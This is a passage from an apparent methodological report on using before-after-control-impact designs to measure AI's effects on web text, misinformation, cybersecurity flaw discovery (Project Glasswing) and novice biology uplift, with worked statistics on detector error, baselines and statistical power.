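| Observed share | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Share after correction with the old sensitivity of 0.90 | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The observed share rises by less than a fifth even though the true share has doubled. Correcting the observed share with the old sensitivity still misses most of the increase.

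A control group helps only partly. Suppose its true share stays at 3.4 per cent, but its observed share falls from 5.0 to 4.0 per cent because the detector has become worse. The BACI contrast is then about 2.0 points. This is closer to the true 3.4 points than the before-after change of 0.9, but it is still only 0.58 (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times the true value. If the detector worsens more in one group than in the other, the contrast could be too large or too small.

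Researchers can address this case of a changing instrument by keeping a fixed sample of items whose origin is known and running the detector on it at every wave, which reveals any change in the detector. To detect a change in the models, they also have to add a batch of text from current models at each wave and estimate the detector's sensitivity on that text.

The sample has to contain far more human-made items than AI-made ones. With 200 AI-made texts, a measured sensitivity of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.07, which puts the second wave's true share between 6.1 and 7.7 per cent. An error of 0.01 in the specificity changes the estimate more, to 5.2 per cent if the specificity is really 0.97 or 8.4 per cent if it is 0.99. Human-made texts are easy to find, because almost anything written before late 2022 will do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*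 (2025) tested its detector on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022 and found five false positives, a rate of 0.10 per cent.

### How much text AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied this kind of correction to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies part of the web. They estimated false-positive rates from the early copies, which contained almost no AI text, and sensitivity from four sets of texts of known origin. By August 2026, about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

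The detectors' error rates differed by language, so one correction for the whole web would have been wrong. One of the two detectors caught only 15 per cent of AI text in a multilingual test, and the team used it only on pages with English text. They estimated that 33 per cent of English-only pages and 17 per cent of pages without English contained AI text. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.6 percentage points in February 2023 to 15.8 in August 2026, a BACI contrast of 15.2 points. This contrast measures how much faster AI text spread in English, not its total spread, because writers in every language had AI tools.

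Much of this AI text probably has few readers. It was most common on the least-linked 90 per cent of sites (27.5 per cent of their pages) and least common on the most-linked ones (11.6 per cent). Links are only a rough guide to readership, but a count of pages is clearly a poor measure of views.

AI text isn't necessarily false. In the newspaper study, researchers checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written, and found at least one invented claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. The difference is large, but it comes from a control-impact comparison. Visokay and colleagues note that AI use in that study was concentrated in small local papers, which may have made more mistakes before AI too.

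**Excess vocabulary** is a second method, and it needs no detector. Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can compare how many texts contain those words with the number expected from earlier trends. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) applied this method to 379 marker words in 1.19 million biomedical papers.

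One of the markers is the ordinary word "these". The trend from 2018 to 2022 implied that 33 per cent of abstracts would contain it in December 2025, but 50 per cent did. AI must therefore have altered at least 17 per cent of the abstracts, if the trend is right. The bound can be tightened, because AI can add the word only to abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, which were 67 per cent of the total:

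share written with AI help ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 0.25

Counting a single word gives a low bound because AI doesn't put that word in every text. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers with at least one word from a larger set, chosen so that nearly every AI-edited paper would contain one. They estimated that 89 per cent of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI help. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used an earlier version of the method and gave a lower bound of 10 per cent for abstracts in 2024. The newer method gives 31 per cent for the same year, so most of the difference between the two 2024 estimates comes from the method.

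This is a before-after design with an extrapolated trend, and the counterfactual becomes less reliable each year. People may pick up AI's favourite words in their own writing, or start avoiding them, and Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which effect is stronger. Two checks are available:

- **Control words.** *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) applied a similar calculation to "red", "blue" and "yellow", which AI has no reason to favour. The number of papers with these words in 2024 exceeded the projection by 0.6 per cent of all papers, against 5.9 and 7.8 per cent for two groups of marker words. Subtracting the control leaves 5.3 and 7.2.
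- **Placebo dates.** Topaz and Bahl objected that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many texts AI has touched. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) takes up the objection by computing the same statistic for years before language models were in use.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 85 per cent of papers from South Korea and 28 per cent of those from the UK. But British authors already used many of the marker words, so the estimate, which is a lower bound, falls further below the true share for the UK. Suppose AI edits half the papers in two countries, and 95 per cent of edited papers contain a marker. If 40 per cent of unedited papers contain one, the formula gives 46 per cent. If 80 per cent do, it gives 38 per cent. This makes the gap between South Korea and the UK look larger than it is, but the effect is too small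 to explain all 57 points.

Mistakes by the operators of influence campaigns are sometimes better evidence of AI use than a detector's results. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in one AI-driven campaign and found leaked instructions to the language model on 50 of them, including English snippets in articles for French readers. These leaks are strong evidence that the 50 sites used AI, but they give only a minimum count, which will fall if operators become more careful.

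*Generative propaganda* comes closest to measuring an effect of AI on misinformation. It studies a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study compares the site only with its own past, so it can't rule out other causes, such as a larger budget. Similar sites that had not yet adopted AI could serve as a control group.

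Researchers could find such sites in a systematic record like the one that Lai and colleagues found missing. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) draws on automated monitoring of content from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. It can provide a baseline for the next generation of tools, but it probably came too late to provide one for the first, because AI companies were already reporting state-backed misuse of their models in 2024.

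### What people see on European platforms

The European Union's code of conduct on disinformation has "structural indicators" meant to show how much misinformation large platforms carry. A consortium of fact-checkers and researchers has measured them twice in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers March and April 2025, and the *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers October 2025.

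In each wave the consortium collected posts on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, mostly by searching for about 100 keywords per language. It then drew 500 posts per platform and country. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people see. Professional fact-checkers judged each post, and the indicator is

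prevalence = misleading posts / (misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) later recalculated the first wave's figures to allow for disagreement between fact-checkers and for the choice of keywords. The table shows these figures beside those of the second wave, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

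| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
| Facebook | 14.0% (12.0–16.0) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 7.6% (6.2–9.0) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 1.7% (0.9–2.6) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

Science Feedback reported increases on TikTok and YouTube. The TikTok increase is uncertain because the October figure lies inside the spring interval. Keyword choice alone widens that interval from 17.9–22.6 to 12.6–25.5. Both waves used the same search framework, so some of this error should cancel when the waves are compared, though how much is unclear. Prevalence on French TikTok, the highest of any platform and country, was about 43 per cent in the spring and 39 per cent in October.

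YouTube's October figure is above the spring interval, but the researchers collected the data differently in the two waves. YouTube gave them access to its data interface in time for the second wave, and they merged the results with those from their earlier method.

Neither increase can be attributed to AI, because the comparison has no control group. AI tools were available in all four countries throughout. Several platforms had cut back their fact-checking in early 2025, and the EU code became enforceable that July.

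The second wave also measured for the first time how much of the misinformation was AI-made. The share was 24 per cent on TikTok, 19 per cent on YouTube and 7 per cent on Facebook. Fact-checkers judged this by eye and only for images and video, so the true shares are probably higher. Platform labels helped little because only 16.5 per cent of the AI-made items carried one. As generated video improves, fact-checkers will miss more of it, so later waves will need the correction for sensitivity.

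About 6 per cent of viewed TikTok posts on these topics are both misleading and AI-made (25 per cent × 24 per cent). This share doesn't measure AI's effect on misinformation, because some of the posts might have been made without AI. For example, one YouTube video in the sample shows an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" claiming that honey raises testosterone. AI added to the prevalence of misinformation if the video exists only because it cost almost nothing to make, but not if its maker would otherwise have hired an actor to make the same claim.

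Studies of how far such posts spread have the same limitation. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compares the spread of AI-made and other misinformation on X. This comparison can show whether AI-made posts reach more people, but not whether AI has increased the total amount of misinformation people see.

### Beliefs and trust

Most evidence on beliefs comes from one-off experiments like those Lai and colleagues counted. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), people rated fake news articles on climate, gender and vaccines, and trusted the AI-written ones about as much as the human-written ones. This suggests that AI can replace human writers of fake news, which could affect the cost of producing it. It doesn't show how seeing more such articles for months would affect people's beliefs.

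*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) comes closer to a BACI design. Participants answered a questionnaire before and after using a discussion platform with one of several AI tools, and the analysis compares changes in their answers across the groups. Some questions were about whether AI-generated content is accurate and whether AI can help reduce misinformation. But the answers are opinions about AI, and a single study session is too short for a loss of trust in the news to develop.

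### A design that could work

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied a problem related to misinformation. It compared posts on websites that host fake sexual images with synthetic controls, before and after the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025. On one site, the "AI-generated" category gained about 103 more posts a week than its synthetic control. The category ranked first of 51 series in a placebo test (p = 0.02). Because the site had its own category labels, the researchers did not have to identify AI-generated posts themselves.

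A similar design could test a tool for making content. Suppose a video platform introduces an AI generator in one language after another over a year. The units are languages. The impact group is the languages that have the tool, and the control group is those that don't have it yet, as in Callaway and Sant'Anna's method for staggered adoption. Ideally, the company chooses the order at random.

The outcome should be the share of viewed posts that contain misinformation, regardless of who or what made them. This avoids the need for an AI detector, and the estimated effect excludes AI misinformation that only replaces other misinformation. Fact-checkers' standards can drift, so they should also judge a fixed set of old posts again at each wave.

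If the countries in the impact group hold elections a month after the tool arrives, misinformation about politics would rise even if the tool had no effect, but misinformation about health probably wouldn't. Researchers can therefore calculate the contrast separately for each topic, measuring misinformation as a share of viewed posts on that topic.

| | Health | National politics |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with the tool | 20% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
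| Languages still waiting | 20% → 21% | 10% → 11% |
| BACI contrast | +5 points | +8 points |

The 8 points combine the effects of the tool and the election, while the 5 points are more likely to come from the tool alone. Health is also a good topic to watch because it accounted for more than half of the AI-made misinformation that Science Feedback found on TikTok and YouTube. For politics, researchers could subtract the rise around an earlier election in the same country, before the tool existed. The staggered launch dates also help separate the two effects.

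Misinformation can spill over between languages because creators can translate successful videos and people watch videos in more than one language. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which about a third of repeated misinformation claims appeared in several languages. This spillover would make the contrast too small. Researchers can check for it by searching the waiting languages for claims and clips that first appeared elsewhere, and by splitting those languages by how many claims they share with the impact group, as with connected occupations. Closely linked languages should get the tool together. Slovaks, for example, often watch Czech content, and Science Feedback had to use X's Czech filter to find posts in Slovak.

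Other AI generators would be available in every language throughout, so the contrast would show only what the built-in tool adds to them.

The formula for the variance of a BACI contrast shows how much data this would take. If 10 per cent of posts are misleading, a sample of 500 posts gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. This example also assumes that each language's true prevalence drifts by about 2 points from wave to wave.

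| Languages in each group | Waves before and after | Posts to check | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 2,000 | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 4,000 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 20,000 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 3 and 3 | 60,000 | 0.9 points |

With two languages in each group, or four in total like the EU project, even a 5-point effect would usually not be statistically significant. Only the design in the last row could reliably detect a 3-point effect, and it would require checking 60,000 posts on a single platform, five times as many as the EU project's second wave sampled across six. A story that spreads across many European countries would make the true error larger, because misinformation rates in different languages would no longer drift independently.

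Researchers could also study beliefs in the same languages by surveying a fixed group of speakers of each at every wave about specific false claims and trust in the news. This would detect a loss of trust that occurs in each language as the tool reaches it, but not one that occurs everywhere at once.

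## Effects on cyber and biological security

The misinformation design uses languages that a tool has not reached yet as the control group. Computer security rarely offers one, because an attacker in one country can use AI against victims in any other. Defenders use the same models as attackers, so a BACI contrast gives only the net effect of a release. Incident records also cover only what somebody noticed and reported.

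### Reported and actual incidents

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that victims detect and report

Suppose an AI tool helps one group of firms to block attacks and also to notice the ones that get through.

| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the tool, before | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Firms with the tool, after | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Firms without it, before and after | 100 | 30% | 30 |

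Reported incidents rise by 60 per cent at the firms with the tool, although actual incidents fall by 20 per cent. On a log scale, the BACI contrast for reported incidents (0.47) is the sum of the contrasts for actual incidents (−0.22) and for the share of incidents reported (+0.69). These two effects cannot be separated using incident records alone. A firm could estimate the share of incidents it detects by having its own testers stage harmless mock attacks at a steady rate.

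Lists of exploited software flaws have the same weakness. For the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with new evidence of exploitation. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239, and the US government's list had 82. A list's coverage can also change. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began cataloguing many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a website builder.

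A study therefore has to say which outcome it means.

| Outcome | What a rise could mean | A more informative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Worse software, or a more thorough search | Flaws found for a fixed search budget on the same code |
| Flaws exploited | More attacks, or better detection | Flaws exploited within a fixed time of publication, from one list |
| Time to patch | Slower repairs, or a longer queue of reports | Share of reported flaws patched within 90 days |
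| Money lost | More crime, fuller reporting, or one huge theft | Number of firms that lose more than a set amount |

According to Garrity, the number of security flaws entered in the main public catalogue grew by 45 per cent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10 per cent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. They often exploit flaws months or years after publication, so the gap between the two growth rates may narrow later.

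Measures of how fast attackers exploit flaws give conflicting results. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent, after rising in 2025. There was also a pre-trend, as Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time from publication to inclusion in the US government's list had already dropped from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025.

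### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The programme resembles a BACI study because some organisations had the model and others didn't.

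| Part of the design | In Project Glasswing |
|---|---|
| Units | Organisations that build or maintain widely used software |
| Impact group | The roughly 50 partners |
| Control group | Makers of comparable software without access |
| Baseline | The months before partners first used the model |
| Outcomes | Serious flaws found, flaws exploited, share patched within 90 days, money lost |

The baseline can't end on 7 April, because many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. An earlier cut-off is also a problem, because AI hacking ability was already improving. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, describes a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was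 already improving rapidly.

Selection is a larger problem. Anthropic chose organisations whose software is critical, and makers and attackers may have been increasing their effort on such software faster than elsewhere even without the programme. The largest partners have almost no control group, since no comparable maker of a desktop operating system or a mobile platform stayed outside the programme. Smaller partners have a better one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later. Anthropic considered these suitable too, so the period before they joined gives the fairest comparison for the first 50, using methods for staggered adoption.

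Spillovers could bias the contrast in either direction, as they can in employment studies. If attackers turn from the partners to organisations without access, the contrast exaggerates the benefit. If the partners repair open-source code that the controls also use, the contrast understates the benefit. Researchers could look for diverted attacks among the organisations most like the partners, and record which controls use the repaired code.

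The interval was also only 63 days, because on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's disclosure policy, like the industry's usual practice, gives developers 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so a flaw reported on the first day could stay out of the catalogues until July. By the time the main outcome appeared in the data, the control group had access to a similar model. Other capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were also on sale during the 63 days, so the control group was never without AI.

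Even a well-matched comparison would therefore estimate how a head start of about two months affects the discovery of flaws, but it could provide little evidence about attacks.

### What Epoch AI and the partners found

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) assesses finding flaws and exploiting them separately. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The counterfactual is the earlier trend, which is reasonable for test scores because attackers and defenders cannot influence them.

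Epoch AI counted published flaws at 21 organisations that had used the model, because no benchmark with room for improvement measured the ability to find flaws. In this before-after comparison, high- and critical-severity flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142 per cent in April and by 262 per cent in May. The whole catalogue grew by 45 per cent over the half-year, which suggests that most of the May rise was specific to these organisations. The catalogue is a crude control, because its half-year figure includes the months before the launch and the 21 organisations' own flaws.

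But the organisations also received up to $100 million in credits, so they may simply have searched much harder. Epoch AI concludes that the gain for a fixed budget is unclear. The code library curl is a counter-example to the spike, as Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it after developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Running the old and new models on the same code with equal budgets would separate the effect of the model from that of the spending.

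In a May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The update gives one financial example, in which the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. None of the figures compares attacks on partners with attacks on other organizations.

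Patching has been much slower than discovery. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
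| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share patched mixes old reports with new ones that developers have had no time to fix. Tracking only the May reports would give a better figure. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39 per cent of them would have a patch more than five months later, well past the 90-day window. Anthropic may be missing some patches that developers released without announcing them.

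The May update also gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. At that point developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, and the average can only include patched flaws. Suppose developers fix four of ten flaws after 14 days and the other six are still open after 60 days. The average time to patch would be 14 days, even though most of the flaws had been open for at least 60.

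Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. Some details came later but did not settle the matter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written about five months after the launch, compared Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws with its dashboard. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and the dashboard 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the developers had rated, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two most serious classes and the developers put 51.3 per cent there, so a count of "serious" flaws depends heavily on who rates them.

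The counting rules have changed too. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because the company had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Anyone using these totals as a baseline needs the old figures recalculated under the new rules.

Garrity's July report traced 126 catalogue entries to Anthropic's findings, and attackers had exploited one of them. In a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI, they had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the impact so far was real but modest. Glasswing was meant to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, but the data can't show how many of the unexploited flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

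### The outages of November 2026

A run of technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 shows how easily a before-after comparison can mislead. AI had become much more capable that year, so it is tempting to infer that it caused the failures. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), published on 18 November, reported on the failures and the panic buying that followed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, collected what each organisation said.

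| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix begun over the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
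| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Later in the month, it became known that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system, but this was separate from the outages.

Nobody who blamed AI had a baseline for the number of such failures in a normal week. Suppose the news reports an average of two large outages a week, and they occur independently. The chance of seven or more in a given week is about 0.5 per cent. The chance that at least one week in a year has seven or more is about 21 per cent, and it is higher still if any seven consecutive days count as a week. An observer who notices the cluster before calculating should use the 21 per cent figure. Reporting also changes after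 a dramatic failure. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website might not have made national news a month earlier.

A carelessly chosen control group would not help. Anthropic chose Glasswing launch partners, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, for the importance of their systems, which is also why their outages make headlines. Comparing them with companies that lacked access could therefore produce a misleading link between access to the model and reported outages.

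The outages have an indirect link to AI. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" after this patching. The government's denial that the outages are linked to each other doesn't rule out the link to AI, because unconnected organisations can each break something while patching in a hurry.

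Researchers could test this with a BACI study. The impact group would be computer systems that needed the PHP repair, and the control group would be systems in the same organisations that don't use PHP. The outcome would be unplanned outages per month before and after the October alert. The contrast would estimate how many extra outages hurried patching caused, but not how many attacks the patches prevented.

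### How many incidents a study needs

Serious incidents are rare, and this limits what any comparison can detect. If incidents are independent, a count of 25 has a typical chance error of 5, the square root of 25, which is 20 per cent. In logs, the squared error of a count is roughly one divided by the count, so

standard error of the log contrast = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of incidents in the four cells of the design: impact and control, before and after. With 25 in each, it is √(4/25) = 0.4.

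A test at the 5 per cent significance level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). With 25 incidents in each cell, the standard error is 0.4, so the effect has to be 2.8 × 0.4 = 1.12 in logs, or a threefold rise.

| Incidents in each cell | Standard error of the log contrast | Smallest rise detectable at 80% power |
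|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | Threefold |
| 100 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 32% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 12% |

A larger control group helps only a little, because the cells with the fewest incidents add the most to the standard error. With 25 incidents in each impact cell and an unlimited number in the control group, the standard error is √(2/25) = 0.28, and the smallest detectable rise is still 2.2-fold. Glasswing's impact group is about 50 organisations, and one exploited flaw had been traced to the programme by July.

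Attacks also come in campaigns, so treating each incident as independent is pseudoreplication. If one criminal group hits five firms with the same method, the five incidents result from one decision. If 400 incidents come from 80 such campaigns, the standard error is 0.22 and the smallest detectable rise is 87 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if the incidents were independent.

### Biological risk: measuring precursors

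Biological attacks are far too rare for this arithmetic. If the world suffers one serious deliberate attack every twenty years, collecting 25 for one cell would take 500 years, and a cell with no attacks can't be used because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A BACI study of biological attacks is therefore impossible, and researchers have to measure precursors, the steps or abilities that an attack would require. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) makes a similar case for tracking what models can do, since incident reporting works only after harm has occurred.

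The most useful reference point is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters. Only four people in the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI, so contamination was low.

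Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on one of those tasks, growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent (p = 0.059). It also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. In a model that pooled the tasks after the fact, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4-fold (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

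The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect of AI. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Counts of four and five are too small for the same reason as in the table of incidents. The intermediate steps are more informative because many more people reached them. The firmest finding is the upper limit, which makes a gain much above 2.6-fold unlikely for those models and novices.

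The result depends on which precursor is measured. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalled that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests of knowledge gave much more alarming results than the laboratory trial, in which both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

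Linking the precursor to the risk is so far a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a repeat of the trial with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. Forecasters predicting the original trial had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

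The reference point is also becoming outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, while 2026 models did better. Newer trials on people provide little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a November trial in which novices planned such lab work on paper with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model offers material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because the sample was small, one participant was an extreme outlier and the result was not statistically significant.

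Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be much more informative. The repeat would need its own internet-only group, because the new recruits may be better or worse at laboratory work than the 2025 recruits. Subtracting the 2025 gap between the two groups from the new gap would then give a BACI contrast for a year or more of progress in AI.

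## Baselines to record before the next deployments

A repeat of the 2025 biology trial would be informative because researchers could compare its results with those of the first. They can add control units, months of follow-up and better statistics to a BACI study after the event, but by then it is too late to take the "before" measurements. So far, having a usable baseline has been mostly a matter of luck. A student health survey was already running when Facebook arrived, and Denmark kept asking firms about AI in a year when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, did not.

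### A student survey that was already running

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in stages, and only people with an email address from an admitted college could join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered adoption to estimate how the site affected students.

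In each term, the impact group was the colleges that already had Facebook, and the control group was the colleges still waiting for it. The outcome came from the National College Health Assessment, a survey that college health professionals developed in 1998 for their own purposes. Twice a year it asked students the same questions about symptoms such as hopelessness and exhaustion, and about treatment for depression. Braghieri and colleagues obtained 17 consecutive waves, from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses. The baseline therefore began four years before the first college got access.

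After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations relative to colleges without it. This is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 25 per cent. The effect grew with longer exposure, up to two and a half years, the longest in the data.

Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective than those that got it later, and their students had worse mental health to begin with. The early and late colleges might also have been on different trends, so Braghieri and colleagues allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend and also tried the newer estimators for staggered data. As a further check, they compared students at the same college in the same wave who had been exposed for different lengths of time. A remaining weakness is that the colleges in the survey got Facebook in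 only four different terms, so there are far fewer separate events than colleges. Still, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a blog post that is scathing about most research on social media and mental health, counts this study among the few with a design that could support causal conclusions.

The survey supplied the outcome, but the team also needed the date each college got access. They had dates for the first 100 colleges from earlier research. For the other 675, they used an internet archive's copies of Facebook's front page, which for about a year listed the newest colleges. The copies were a day and a half apart on average, so most dates are accurate to within two days. In autumn 2005 Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive rarely copied, so the record stops there. The team assumed that colleges missing from their list had joined that autumn (dropping those colleges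 does not change the results).

The study's window was also narrow at the other end, because the survey's designers overhauled the survey after spring 2008, and later waves are hard to compare with earlier ones. If they had overhauled it four years earlier, the study's comparison would probably have been impossible.

### The year Eurostat did not ask

In 2022 Eurostat left the questions about AI out of its yearly survey of how firms use information technology, but Statistics Denmark still asked them. Bonin and colleagues rely on the Danish answers because they count a firm as a new adopter in 2023 only if it reported not using AI in 2022 and reported using it in 2023. Elsewhere in the EU, a firm that said no in 2021 and yes in 2023 could have started at any time in those two years, before or after ChatGPT came out. The Danish answers from 2021 are of limited use because the question was framed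 differently that year.

Asking again from 2023 did not repair the gap, because even in Denmark later adopters have no good control group.

The other half of the Danish data is a monthly register of every wage payment. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same firms with the annual balance sheets that most adoption studies use, the confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 per cent, wide enough to include every result in the paper. With only the balance sheets, they could not have distinguished a fall in employment of the size they found among adopters from no change.

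### What a short baseline costs

A short baseline makes a BACI estimate less precise. The variance of a BACI contrast contains the factor (1/T_B + 1/T_A), where T_B and T_A are the numbers of periods before and after the event. *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019) derives the same term for experiments that measure the same units repeatedly. With 12 periods after the event, the factor is 1 + 1/12 = 1.083 for one period before and 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.167 for 12 periods before. Extending the baseline from one period to 12 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 6.5 and the standard error by a factor of about 2.5.

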